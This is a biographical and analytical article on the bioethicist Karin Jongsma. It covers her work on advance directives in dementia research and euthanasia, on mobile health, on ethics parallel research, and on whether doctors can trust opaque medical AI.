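# Karin Rolanda Jongsma: career and work on the ethics of digital health and medical AI

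## Education, doctoral research and academic posts

Karin Rolanda Jongsma (born 1986) is a Dutch bioethicist. Since 15 February 2026 she has been Professor of Ethics of Medical Biotechnology at the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care, part of the University Medical Center Utrecht (UMC Utrecht). Her best-known work is on the ethics of digital health (the use of apps, sensors, data systems and AI in health care), particularly medical AI. She first studied whether people with dementia can agree in advance to take part in medical research.

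### Training

Jongsma studied in Amsterdam. Her entry in Utrecht University's catalogue of professors, *Prof. dr. K.R. Jongsma*, lists health sciences and "Management policy analysis and entrepreneurship in health and life sciences". The second is presumably the research master's in health policy that she mentions in a UMC Utrecht interview, *Karin Jongsma appointed as Professor*.

In that interview she says she moved into ethics because, as a student, she noticed that discussions of a medical intervention tended to stop once there was evidence that it worked. She kept wondering whether it was good, whether it was better than the alternatives, "and whether we should want it at all". A trial can show that a drug slows memory loss by some months, but more trial data will not settle whether those months are worth the side effects to the person taking it, because that is a question about values.

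She then did ethics research at the Centre for Ethics and Health, a Dutch advisory body, before taking a doctorate in medical ethics at Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam. The doctorate is dated 9 February 2016. Inez de Beaufort and Suzanne van de Vathorst supervised it, and ZonMw, the Dutch funding body for health research, paid for the project. Neither the interview nor the catalogue gives dates for her Amsterdam degrees or her time at the Centre.

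### Consent given in advance

Dementia research needs participants with dementia, but the disease gradually takes away their ability to consent. In most countries, a legal representative, often a spouse or child, then consents on their behalf. Alternatively, people can write an advance research directive while they are still able to decide, stating their wishes about taking part in research after they lose that ability.

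In her dissertation, *Advance directives in dementia research* (2016), Jongsma asked which characteristics of research participants with dementia matter morally, how to understand a conflict between such a patient's past and present wishes, and whether advance directives are an appropriate way to authorise research. She concluded that a directive can provide the initial consent, both legally and morally, as long as additional safeguards protect the participant during the trial.

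In *Beyond competence*, Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015) argue that informed consent serves respect for persons, which requires honouring the decisions of people who can decide and protecting people who no longer can. They consider consent by a representative a poor way to honour those decisions. In studies where researchers interviewed representatives and people with mild dementia separately, the representatives were either too reluctant to enrol their relatives or agreed to trials that did not fit the relatives' own preferences. Many representatives also find the task distressing. Because a representative's consent carries less moral weight than the participant's own, the law generally limits research on this basis to trials that may benefit the participant or that involve minimal risk and burden.

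Jongsma and van de Vathorst base their positive case on precedent autonomy, the continuing authority of a decision someone makes in advance. A marriage or a mortgage stays valid after a person develops dementia, and they see no reason to treat a decision about research differently. They argue that losing the capacity to reaffirm a preference is not the same as renouncing it. For example, a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions still holds when the person is unconscious. They conclude that a directive based on sufficient and up-to-date information should allow someone to join the same range of trials as ordinary consent would, including trials with more than minimal risk.

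Jongsma and van de Vathorst were mainly responding to Rebecca Dresser, an American scholar of law and medical ethics, who had argued that nobody can make a truly informed decision about a mental state they have never been in. They replied that people validly get tattoos without knowing whether they will like them at 65, and that a representative would face an even harder task than the patient, having to imagine both the state of incapacity and another person's view of it. The tattoo reply is the weaker one because a participant with advanced dementia may have forgotten that there is a trial to leave, whereas someone who regrets a tattoo knows it is there.

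Jongsma and van de Vathorst concede that last point and base their safeguards on it. They distinguish risk from burden. Judging a risk takes competence, and a competent judgement remains valid as long as the information behind it was accurate. But people with dementia continue to feel burden, perhaps more than they expected when they signed the directive. Researchers should therefore watch for resistance throughout and stop a procedure when the participant objects more than anticipated. Stopping the procedure does not end participation, however, and they think it defensible to resume later on the basis of the directive. This is in tension with their own statement that withdrawal, unlike consent, need not be an autonomous decision and may happen at any time for any reason. If that is right, it is hard to see why a participant who resists in March and again in May has not withdrawn. Jongsma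 and van de Vathorst do not specify a number of refusals after which the directive lapses.

In *Advance directives in dementia research*, Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015) examined whether clinical researchers in the field would act on such a document, using a qualitative study of 13 interviews. The researchers would exclude a patient whose directive refused research. Most would not comply with a directive agreeing to research. It would mostly serve to start a conversation with the family, and a representative's objection would override it in practice. Thirteen interviews can bring out researchers' reasons but are too few to show how common those reasons are. Even so, the finding raises a difficulty for the dissertation's proposal, because the decision would return to the representatives whose judgement the directive was meant to improve on.

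In *Motivations for people with cognitive impairment to complete an advance research directive*, Jongsma, Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed interviews with 24 people in Germany, aged 45 to 85, who had mild cognitive impairment or had noticed a cognitive decline that tests did not confirm. German law had recently begun to require a directive before people who cannot consent may join research that benefits only their patient group. The large majority welcomed directives, several because they wanted to decide for themselves. Most wanted to discuss the document with a clinician first, and some asked for a partly pre-written template. A few shared Dresser's objection and disliked committing themselves to a situation they had not yet experienced.

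The study's limits affect how strongly its result supports the directives. None of the 24 participants had completed a directive, and the team excluded people with moderate or severe dementia. Since the law had already changed, the interviewers asked how directives should work, not whether they should exist. As disclosed in the paper, Jongsma, its first author, had argued for directives in earlier publications, while her three co-authors describe themselves as neutral.

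### Göttingen and the move to Utrecht

Between Rotterdam and Utrecht, Jongsma was a postdoctoral fellow at the institute for the ethics and history of medicine at the University Medical Center Göttingen in Germany. The center lists her among its former researchers without giving years, so the dates have to be inferred from other sources. *Beyond competence* still gave her address as Rotterdam in October 2015, but the university in Göttingen selected her for a mentoring programme for women academics that same year, according to her UMC Utrecht profile. *Previous Caroline Miles Scholars*, a list kept by the Ethox Centre, an ethics centre in Oxford, describes her as a Göttingen postdoctoral fellow when she visited in 2017. A paper from July 2017 gives only Göttingen as her affiliation, and one that went online on 15 June 2018 gives only Utrecht, so she probably joined UMC Utrecht between those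 dates, though no source gives the month.

Her Göttingen publications belong to a project that ran from 2015 to 2018 with Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. According to University Medical Center Göttingen's *OPARA*, Silke Schicktanz and Aviad Raz led a comparison of German and Israeli patient organisations for dementia and autism. Relatives run some of these organisations and patients run others, and the two kinds may disagree, for instance on whether a cure is desirable. The project concerns the same problem as her dissertation, who may speak for a person who cannot easily speak for themselves, but at the level of health policy.

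In July 2017, Gerhards, Jongsma and Schicktanz published *The relevance of different trust models for representation in patient organizations*, which drew on interviews with representatives in Germany to distinguish delegates from trustees. Delegates pass on what members want and depend on trust among fellow patients. Trustees decide on members' behalf and depend on members' trust in their competence. Some interviewees fitted neither description because they held that only a person with the disease could represent others who had it. Gerhards and colleagues were wary of that claim, since patients with the same condition can disagree. They also drew a parallel with consent in dementia, where a representative who judges a patient's best interests resembles a trustee, and one who tries to reproduce the patient's own decision resembles a delegate.

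### The dispute over euthanasia directives

Soon after moving to Utrecht, Jongsma returned to advance directives, this time in the much harder setting of euthanasia. Dutch law lets a written directive replace a spoken request for euthanasia once a person can no longer make one. In 2016 a doctor acted on such a directive for a woman the ethics literature calls Mrs A, who had Alzheimer's disease. Miller, Dresser and Kim (2018) summarised the Dutch review committee's findings in *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight*. The directive was ambiguously worded. The doctor gave Mrs A sedatives and did not tell her that she was about to die. When she tried to get up during the procedure, family members restrained her so that the doctor could finish.

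Miller and colleagues drew three criticisms of the Dutch system from the case. People struggle to write a thoughtful directive about a condition they can hardly imagine, and they often write it after a diagnosis, when their capacity may already be declining. Oversight is weak, because a single doctor judges capacity when the patient writes the directive and later review depends on what doctors choose to report. Doctors also have too much freedom to decide alone whether deception or force is justified.

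Jongsma, Kars and van Delden, all at UMC Utrecht, replied in *Dementia and advance directives* (2018). They agreed that the case was ethically problematic and that directives need more attention when people draft them, but they disputed two of the supporting arguments.

The first concerned competence. Miller, Dresser and Kim had cited a finding that 40% of patients with mild cognitive impairment lack the capacity for research decisions. Mrs A's symptoms began nine years before her death and doctors diagnosed her five years after they began, so she would have been at high risk of incapacity even by then. She had also changed the directive's wording in a confusing way. The Utrecht researchers replied that other studies show people completing directives in the early phases of dementia, and that one cannot infer incompetence from a diagnosis. In their view, a patient who revises her directive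 to make it specific to dementia may be showing reflection.

The second concerned happiness. Miller, Dresser and Kim had pointed out that people underestimate how well they will adjust to illness, and that Mrs A seemed content at times each day. Jongsma and colleagues questioned whether "adjustment" is the right word, since "patients with dementia do not choose what they forget". A preference no longer binds anybody once the person has chosen to drop it, but it may still bind if the disease has erased it. A person may also write a directive so that her earlier values are followed even if she later seems happy. This is the argument of *Beyond competence*, applied to a decision about death rather than a blood sample or a scan.

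Kim, Miller and Dresser (2018) objected that August, in a short reply titled *Response to*, that they had been misread. They wrote that their claim about Mrs A was probabilistic and that the Utrecht authors had recast it as an absolute claim about everyone with dementia. They also rejected the suggestion that they must believe current well-being always outweighs every other value.

They are largely right about the first complaint, since "high risk of incapacity" does not mean that a diagnosis proves incapacity. But their figure of 40% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is still a minority and concerns decisions about research, not requests for euthanasia. The distinction between choosing and losing a preference does not depend on Mrs A's competence, so it still holds once the misreading is corrected. However, it does not settle how much a lost preference should weigh against the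 visible resistance of a patient who is awake. Jongsma's own answer for a drug trial had been to stop the procedure and perhaps try again later, which is impossible once euthanasia is complete.

Dutch prosecutors charged the doctor, the first such case since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The district court acquitted the doctor on 11 September 2019, according to *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* by Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019); van de Vathorst is Jongsma's former supervisor. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) recounts the acquittal and the Supreme Court's later decision to uphold it. Doctors may therefore act on a directive when a patient with severe dementia can no longer express the wish, but they seldom do. In 2022, six patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia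 on the basis of a directive, compared with 282 patients with dementia who were still competent to ask, according to *No (true) right to die*, an analysis of barriers to assisted death in the Netherlands.

### Fellowships, committees and the chair

Jongsma's visiting fellowships show the same shift in subject. She was in Tübingen in 2015, in medical ethics and the history of medicine, and at Ben-Gurion University in 2017, in sociology and anthropology. Also in 2017, she studied how technology companies influence the health research agenda at Oxford's Ethox Centre. She held research fellowships in Montreal in 2018 and at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study in 2020, then returned to Oxford in 2023, at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. That year she also won a Vidi, a personal grant from the Dutch research council, for a project on collaboration between humans and AI.

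Her committee work extends beyond AI. She has sat on UMC Utrecht's institutional research board and, since April 2023, on the ethics and society committee of EBRAINS, a European infrastructure for brain research. In 2024 she joined a University of Washington working group on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. According to Utrecht University's *Dr. Karin Jongsma*, she also chaired the patient advisory board of iPSpine, a European project on stem-cell treatment for back pain.

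She belonged to the Utrecht Young Academy, a group of early-career researchers at the university, from March 2021 to the end of February 2026. On 1 April 2026 she joined its national counterpart, De Jonge Akademie, which has fifty members and is part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Her term there is five years, according to UMC Utrecht's *Karin Jongsma appointed member of the Young Academy*.

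Jongsma was an associate professor at the Julius Center before she took up the chair. Her group there studies stem-cell technology, neurotechnology and AI. Its main approach is ethics parallel research, which studies the ethics of a technology alongside its development, early enough to change the design. In the 2026 interview, she gave the example of brain implants. Many patients told her group that they cared a great deal about how visible the device would be, which its developers had been less aware of. This preference affects how engineers route the wiring and how large a battery they can use. Jongsma will give her inaugural lecture on 11 February 2027.

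## How her work turned to digital health and AI

A few years before her 2020 fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), Jongsma was writing mostly about dementia and autism. Her NIAS fellowship profile, *Jongsma, Karin*, lists three publications, all about digital health. The publication list in the bibliographic index Exaly, *Karin Rolanda Jongsma* (2024), suggests that the change was gradual. The 2017 paper *The usual suspects: why techno-fixing dementia is flawed* already connects dementia to digital health. In the following years she also wrote about gene editing and organoids, so AI was one of several technologies she took up.

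### Questions about health apps

Jongsma wrote *A mobile revolution for healthcare?* (2018) with Federica Lucivero, a researcher at Oxford's Ethox Centre, where Jongsma had been a visitor the year before. Lucivero did the primary research and wrote the first draft. The paper is about mobile health (mHealth), which uses apps, wearable sensors and other portable devices to track or manage a person's health. Industry and policymakers promised that mHealth would make prevention cheaper, put patients in charge and bring care to people who lacked it.

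Lucivero and Jongsma doubted all of this to some degree. An app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer may miss an early melanoma and falsely reassure the user. An app that tells patients when to measure themselves may train them to follow a medical regimen rather than let them decide how to live. It also gives them work that professionals used to do. Health campaigns by text message miss people who cannot read, and in Western countries users of some of these devices are younger, wealthier and better educated than average.

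Lucivero and Jongsma wanted bioethicists to study how people actually use a device, because this often differs from what its designers intended. Offices that bought computers to eliminate paper, for example, went on printing as much as before, or more. They also wanted ethicists to ask during the design stage whom a particular design would exclude, and whether patients could choose how their clinicians monitor them. Policy discussions were mostly about safety and effectiveness, and Lucivero and Jongsma added the questions of who benefits, who may sell the data and how the relationship between doctor and patient changes. They admitted that very little was known about actual use and harm, so the paper is more useful as a research agenda than as an argument against apps.

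The other 2018 paper, *Digital medicine: an opportunity to revisit the role of bioethicists*, is a two-page commentary, written with Lucivero and Annelien Bredenoord, on what bioethicists themselves should do about digital medicine. Jongsma and Bredenoord cited it two years later for the view that ethical guidance on the design of health technology improves when it includes the users' perspective.

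Bredenoord, a bioethicist then at UMC Utrecht, had written on the ethics of organoids. Wyatt and Lysen mention in *Examining patient perspectives on artificial intelligence in health care* that she later became rector of Erasmus University Rotterdam. Bredenoord and Jongsma worked together on organoid storage for cystic fibrosis research, an app for pregnant women, a general method for ethicists, and AI in pathology.

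### A blood-pressure app in pregnancy

High blood pressure disorders occur in about 10% of pregnancies. One of them, preeclampsia, can endanger mother and child, and women at risk may have to visit a clinic from every two weeks to every day. In the SAFE@home study at two Utrecht hospitals, women at risk measured their own blood pressure every weekday morning from the 16th week of pregnancy and sent in the reading through an app or website. A reading above 140/90, or a report of symptoms, set off an alarm on a hospital dashboard, which midwives or obstetric nurses reviewed.

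For *User Experiences With and Recommendations for Mobile Health Technology for Hypertensive Disorders* (2020), Jongsma, van den Heuvel and colleagues asked these women what using it was like. They invited 103 women, and 52 filled in questionnaires. Jongsma and a research assistant also interviewed 11 by telephone.

The women mostly valued reassurance. Nine of the 11 had joined expecting it, and eight said that close monitoring made them feel safe. Nine said that fewer hospital visits made their pregnancy more relaxed. All 11 considered the clinicians' expertise indispensable, and they were relieved that acting on the readings was not up to them alone.

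One woman whose blood pressure had always been high never saw a green light on the monitor and found the constant orange and red stressful. The symptom list included a question about whether she could feel the baby move, which is upsetting in the first trimester, when it is too early to expect that. Six women found daily measuring too burdensome or too medical, especially once their readings were stable. Another had expected fewer hospital visits and ended up with more. Jongsma and colleagues drew seven recommendations from these experiences, including personal alarm thresholds, flexible measuring times and not overstating the benefits an individual patient can expect.

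The findings on empowerment, the question raised in 2018, were mixed. Seven of the interviewees said the app helped them control their health and bring their view to consultations. But only half of the questionnaire respondents felt they had enough opportunity to organise their care themselves, and 30 of the 52 wanted more influence over clinical decisions. The women were willing to take responsibility for measuring but not for interpreting the results.

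The study provided much less evidence about access. Participants needed a smartphone or tablet with an internet connection and good Dutch or English, so the people Lucivero and Jongsma had worried about could not take part. All 11 interviewees were white, and eight had a higher professional or university education. They had also volunteered for digital monitoring, which probably made them more favourable to it than other patients. Jongsma and colleagues acknowledge the problems of self-selection and education, and warn that women at lower risk, who have less to gain, might find the same routine less worthwhile.

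### Ethics parallel research

In *Ethics parallel research*, Jongsma and Bredenoord (2020) set out a general method for this kind of work. They start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early in its development, when its effects on society are hard to foresee, but difficult to change once those effects are plain. Jongsma and Bredenoord want ethicists to be involved before and during design and to stay through the first tests in practice, when they can compare the intended use with the actual one.

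The ethicist works alongside the scientists and learns how the technology functions. The ethicist also clarifies what people disagree about in a confused public debate. For example, a dispute about editing the genes of embryos may really be about the moral status of an embryo, or about how much it matters that children are genetically related to their parents. The ethicist interviews or surveys future users and gives patients a say in what the research is about. The method also considers "soft impacts", such as effects on identity, autonomy and relationships, which a calculation of costs and risks leaves out. Jongsma and Bredenoord list six such ingredients, but do not claim that any of them is new or that every project needs all six.

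Jongsma and Bredenoord give the example of a bank that stores organoids for future research. Ordinary informed consent fits this case badly, because donors cannot agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. Jongsma and Bredenoord point to "consent for governance", in which donors agree at the start to how the bank is run, and the bank takes on continuing duties of privacy, oversight and benefit sharing. Jongsma's dissertation dealt with a related difficulty, in which a person also has to decide now about research that comes later.

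In UMC Utrecht's 2026 interview, which discusses brain implants, Jongsma says researchers often believe they already know what patients want. A team with that belief might choose an implant's battery for its running time and never ask how it looks. If the ethicist hears patients' objections to a visible device while it is still being designed, the engineers can look for a smaller battery. After a clinical trial has begun, the same change could require a new device and perhaps new surgery.

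However, the interviews cannot settle how much inconvenience a less visible implant is worth if its smaller battery needs recharging or replacing more often. Jongsma and Bredenoord accept this limit. Their method provides material for a moral judgement, which they suggest making by reflective equilibrium, that is, by adjusting general principles and views about particular cases until they fit together.

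Jongsma and Bredenoord warn against "going native", where an ethicist who attends a laboratory's meetings, and perhaps depends on its grant, comes to share the researchers' hopes. They also warn against "ethics washing", where the ethicist's presence makes a project look more responsible than it is. They say ethicists should be open about the collaboration and any financial support, and that involving an outside ethicist may help when a project proposes specific guidelines.

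This is only a partial answer. Disclosure lets readers discount the advice but does not make it more independent. An outsider who arrives when the guidelines are being written will also have missed the small design decisions that were the reason for embedding an ethicist. Jongsma and Bredenoord describe the approach as constructive, aimed at enabling and improving technology, which could make it awkward to recommend dropping a project. They do leave that possibility open for embryo editing, where they write of deciding "how (if ever) to proceed". However, they do not compare projects with and without an embedded ethicist, so how much independence is lost remains a matter of judgement.

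*Thinking "ethical" when designing an international, cross‐disciplinary biomedical research consortium* recommends using the method beyond single projects, in the large biomedical research programme LifeTime. The recommendation rests partly on a personal communication from Jongsma and Bredenoord, so it is not an independent test of the method.

### The move to AI

Jongsma's NIAS fellowship was part of a theme group on AI in medical practice, organised with the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Her question was "How can physicians decide well when using (opaque) medical AI?" According to NIAS, she planned to answer it through case studies of AI in clinical use, reasoning that the technology's effects will largely depend on how people decide to use it.

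A midwife who receives an alarm from the pregnancy app can see that the reading was above 140, but a pathologist may be unable to see why software marked part of an image as suspicious. Jongsma's 2021 paper with Juan Manuel Durán deals with whether doctors can trust such opaque systems. The empirical work on how doctors might use them came mainly from a larger project, Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Making (RAIDIO).

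RAIDIO ran from June 2020 to June 2024, funded by NWO, the Dutch research council. Maastricht University's *NWO research grant for Sally Wyatt* lists four applicants: Bredenoord, Jongsma, Megan Milota and Sally Wyatt. Milota teaches narrative medicine at UMC Utrecht, and Wyatt is professor of digital cultures at Maastricht. They proposed to study the digital transition in pathology and radiology and to evaluate what role AI should ethically have in clinical decisions. Jojanneke Drogt, who had a background in anthropology, biomedical science and philosophy, joined as the doctoral researcher.

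#### Interviews with pathology staff

For *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 pathologists, seven laboratory technicians and two computer scientists at UMC Utrecht and Radboudumc, the university hospital in Nijmegen. Both pathology departments had already largely switched from microscopes to digital images, which AI needs.

Nearly all of them expected AI to save time. One pathologist said that diagnosing basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, took up 20 to 25% of the working day, and would happily have handed the task to AI. Others thought image recognition was the wrong target, since they could make a simple diagnosis in a second but needed minutes to write the report. They disagreed about whether AI should ever decide a case alone. Most assumed that the pathologist would remain responsible for the diagnosis and would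 overrule the software when necessary.

Several respondents saw no need to understand the software's inner workings, and some compared it to a telephone, which people use without knowing how it works. They cared instead that someone could check its performance and reproduce its results. The comparison is too generous to the software, because a telephone failure is usually obvious, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one. A system can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Some more cautious respondents could do without an explanation when software counts dividing cells, but wanted one if it were to diagnose a complex disease or predict its course.

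Drogt and colleagues recommended that departments take a pragmatic attitude to AI, match training to the task and set aside time to think about how responsibilities are changing.

#### Observation and film

Because telephone interviews could not show how pathologists work, Milota and Drogt began observing the department in Nijmegen in October 2021. They followed staff through their tasks and sat in on training sessions and meetings of the AI research team. In *Making AI's Impact on Pathology Visible*, Milota, Drogt and Jongsma (2023) report that staff had been dictating their findings through AI-supported headsets for years. No interviewee had mentioned this, perhaps because they did not think of it as medical AI.

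The observations also showed that automating the easy work is not straightforward. Preparing tissue is a craft in which technicians adapt the protocol to the sample, and each laboratory has its own staining recipes. Pathologists learn to read the results through a long apprenticeship. The simple cases are the most likely to be automated, so Milota and colleagues ask whether trainees should still learn to do them unaided.

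Milota and Drogt, who had never made a film before, also filmed the department. Some staff who had agreed to interviews and observation declined to appear on camera. Their film, *Samples to Slides*, follows the laboratory's work and is meant to start discussions about AI with people who have never seen that work, according to Utrecht University's *New ethnographic film reveals the world of pathology*. For a master's thesis supervised by Milota, Knol (2025) used screenings for three audiences to study public views of AI in health care.

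This was ethics parallel research in practice, and it carried the risk that Jongsma and Bredenoord had described. Milota and colleagues openly report that they became "accepted outsiders" and that staff developed a sense of common purpose with them. They also acknowledge relying on Shoko Vos, a member of the RAIDIO team inside the department, to introduce them to colleagues, suggest cases and correct their descriptions. They concede that two years in one department gave them depth rather than comparison with other sites.

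#### Radiologists and the hype

The project's later interview paper is some evidence that the researchers remained critical despite their closeness. *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, Milota and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with ten radiologists, seven pathologists and four computer scientists, all at UMC Utrecht. The radiologists and pathologists agreed that AI had not yet lived up to its hype. Drogt and colleagues call for "healthy skepticism" and more discussion of whether AI is the right answer to a department's problems.

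Their views depended largely on which system they had encountered first. The pathologists knew software that counts dividing cells, and its early success had made them cautiously optimistic. The radiologists had a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It was very accurate, but they still had to check its results, and some found its notifications disruptive. If radiologists check every scan, a missed clot is less likely to harm the patient, but the software saves little time. They get the full benefit only if they trust it enough to check less, which increases the risk.

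These interviews took place between June 2020 and December 2021, in departments that considered themselves ahead of other hospitals. Many respondents doubted that the larger hopes for AI would come true within ten years. They made that forecast before the current generation of general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The trade-off between checking and saving time, however, does not depend on the model.

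Drogt brought this research together in a doctoral thesis, *Enriching expertise with artificial intelligence*, awarded on 7 January 2025. It opens with computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. When Drogt began in 2020, there was still little AI in diagnostic practice. Drogt asks which kinds of expertise doctors should be willing to hand over to AI and which should remain with people, and how to judge whether AI's effect on that expertise is desirable.

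According to UMC Utrecht, Drogt is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Julius Center and has extended the work to cardiology and neonatology. Drogt and Milota both still work with Jongsma as part of Value Alignment in Medical AI, a project she leads. The project studies whose values medical AI takes into account, and why, according to EWUU (2026), an alliance of Dutch universities and UMC Utrecht.

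## Trusting medical AI that nobody can inspect

Jongsma's question at NIAS was how doctors can decide well when they use opaque AI. Part of her answer is a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* with Juan Manuel Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue in three steps:

1. A tool that explains an opaque algorithm is itself opaque, so adding one only moves the problem.
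2. Doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can inspect it.
3. Doctors need a justified belief before they act on a result, but the belief alone does not justify the action.

Jongsma and Juan Manuel Durán conclude that hospitals should not reject an algorithm merely because it is a black box, and that doctors should not blindly follow even a reliable one.

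Both authors contributed equally, according to the paper. The claim about reliability is based on computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Nico Formanek, a researcher at the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). The discussion of what doctors and patients should do with a result is closer to Jongsma's field.

### Opacity and the tools meant to reduce it

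A black box algorithm is one whose steps from input to output people cannot follow. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, a term Paul Humphreys defined. In Durán and Formanek's version, a process is opaque to people who lack access to the steps that justify its result and cannot check them all with the time and mental capacity they have. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could check every step of a program that only prints "hello world", but nobody can do this for a complex self-learning algorithm. If someone stopped it midway, no person or team could say what state it was in, how it got there or what it would do next. Publishing a company's secret code or teaching doctors to program would not help much, because the computation would still be too large for people to check.

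A common response is to add a second algorithm that shows which features the first one relied on. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that classifies skin cancers. The second algorithm might relate each diagnosis to the size, shape and colour of the mole and display the result as a heatmap or a decision tree. They ask why a doctor should believe the display. The second algorithm may leave out variables that mattered or group the data misleadingly, and it may be as hard to inspect as the classifier. The doctor would need a further reason to trust it, which would itself need justifying, and so on. A later paper, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, accepts this part of the argument.

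This is a good argument against trusting a heatmap just because it looks convincing. It is less effective against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wanted high-stakes fields to use models that people can interpret without a second algorithm to explain them. Durán and Jongsma respond to that proposal only by asking whether interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. The answer depends on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model for a given task, and they offer no figures.

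A similar regress threatens their own view, since a test of reliability can itself be unreliable. Durán and Formanek describe a simulation that relies on a faulty random number generator. They require every source of reliability to be reliable in turn, and admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain ends. In medicine the chain can often end outside the computer, for instance with a biopsy that confirms or refutes the diagnosis. But researchers can also test a heatmap from the outside, by altering the part of the image it highlights and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. The regress therefore shows only that explanation tools need evidence of reliability too, not that they cannot justify trust.

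### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose version Durán and Formanek adapted, used the example of a coffee machine. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, but if an unreliable machine makes one by luck, there is little reason to expect another.

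Computational reliabilism applies this to computers. People are justified in believing a result if it comes from an algorithm that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results trustworthy | an unreliable system got the first results right by luck)

Durán and Jongsma imagine a black box system called "dose-AI" that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. The staff cannot reconstruct how it arrives at a dose. They are nevertheless justified in believing that the dose is right, because dose-AI is reliable. Everything then depends on the evidence for its reliability, for which Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from the 2018 paper:

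- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's output with known solutions, and validation compares it with experimental data. Developers of dose-AI might check its calculations against doses already worked out, and then check how patients fared.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of a model or is an artefact, such as the product of a poor simplification. Researchers can build several different models and see whether they agree.
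- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This covers the methods of designing, coding and running algorithms as well as the record of a particular product.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of the people who evaluate and approve the system.

The definition is easy to meet. "Most of the time" could mean 51%, and the formal version only requires a reliable system to do better than a lucky one. A hospital can't tell from either version how often dose-AI may be wrong, or by how much, although a dose that is 2% too high is a very different error from one that is ten times too high.

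Durán and Jongsma also make the odd choice to emphasise expert knowledge most, because medicine depends so heavily on it. Durán and Formanek had called it a rather weak source, since experts can be idiosyncratic, and considered verification and validation stronger. Medicine's dependence on expert judgement does not make that judgement better evidence, but it is a reason to involve local experts, because a system may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Durán and Jongsma mention IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Its reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

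### From a reliable result to a treatment

Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in preterm babies. Doctors who all put safety first could cite the same data for different decisions. Some would give antibiotics at once, and so treat some babies who would never have become ill. Others would wait for symptoms, because they consider the side effects of antibiotics proportionate only once a baby is certain to develop the infection, and would sometimes start treatment too late.

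If one in four of the flagged babies went on to develop sepsis, treating all of them would mean giving antibiotics to three babies who did not need them for each one who did. Better validation could make the estimate of that ratio more precise, but could not show whether the ratio was acceptable. Some of the disagreement may still be factual, and doctors might come to agree if they learned more about how antibiotics harm preterm babies or how fast the infection develops. Durán and Jongsma's point applies to any disagreement that remains.

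Critics had warned that AI could bring back paternalism if it ranked treatments by how long they extend life, when some patients would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is giving patients no choice, which a fully transparent system could also do. They want the system to rank several suitable treatments, with either the system or the doctor providing information about risks and side effects. In their view, the doctor must be able to explain the treatments to the patient but need not be able to explain the algorithm.

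The journal published several commentaries on the paper. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept the gap between belief and moral justification. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues doubt that facts and values can be separated so clearly. Even a diagnostic algorithm may contain assumptions about what a healthy or normal body is. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, doctor and patient have little chance of finding out what assumptions about pain, long life or resuscitation are built into it.

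This is a serious objection to the proposal for a ranked list, because its order may depend on the same hidden assumptions. Durán and Jongsma replied to their commentators two months later in *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They agree that the weight of black box algorithms in treatment decisions is still an open question, but they do not discuss hidden values.

Another commentator proposed "design publicity" as a remedy, in which developers would disclose the goals and values behind a system, how they translated these into code, how well the system performs and what changes when they retrain it. For a skin cancer classifier, this would include whether the training images covered different lighting conditions and ethnic groups. None of this requires opening the black box, so it suits computational reliabilism, although Durán and Jongsma's reply does not take it up. However, developers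 can only disclose the values they know about. If training on past treatment decisions has biased an algorithm towards longer survival, its developers may be as unaware of this as the patient.

### Whether reliability requires transparency

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Durán and Jongsma write that "more transparency in algorithms is not always necessary". Later, when they suggest adding transparency to the indicators of reliability, they call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In both places, transparency means revealing an algorithm's inner workings, so the statements conflict.

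If transparency were necessary for reliability, the main argument would fail. Durán and Jongsma hold that transparency tools cannot overcome opacity, so no black box could qualify as reliable. They present the later statement that transparency is necessary as something they had already suggested, but earlier they had claimed only that it contributes to trust. Most plausibly, they consider transparency one useful indicator among several and wrote "necessary" by mistake.

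Véliz and colleagues noticed the conflict and asked for clarification. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma call computational reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency" that does not require "opening" the algorithm. This supports the weaker reading, though they do not revisit the sentence that caused the conflict.

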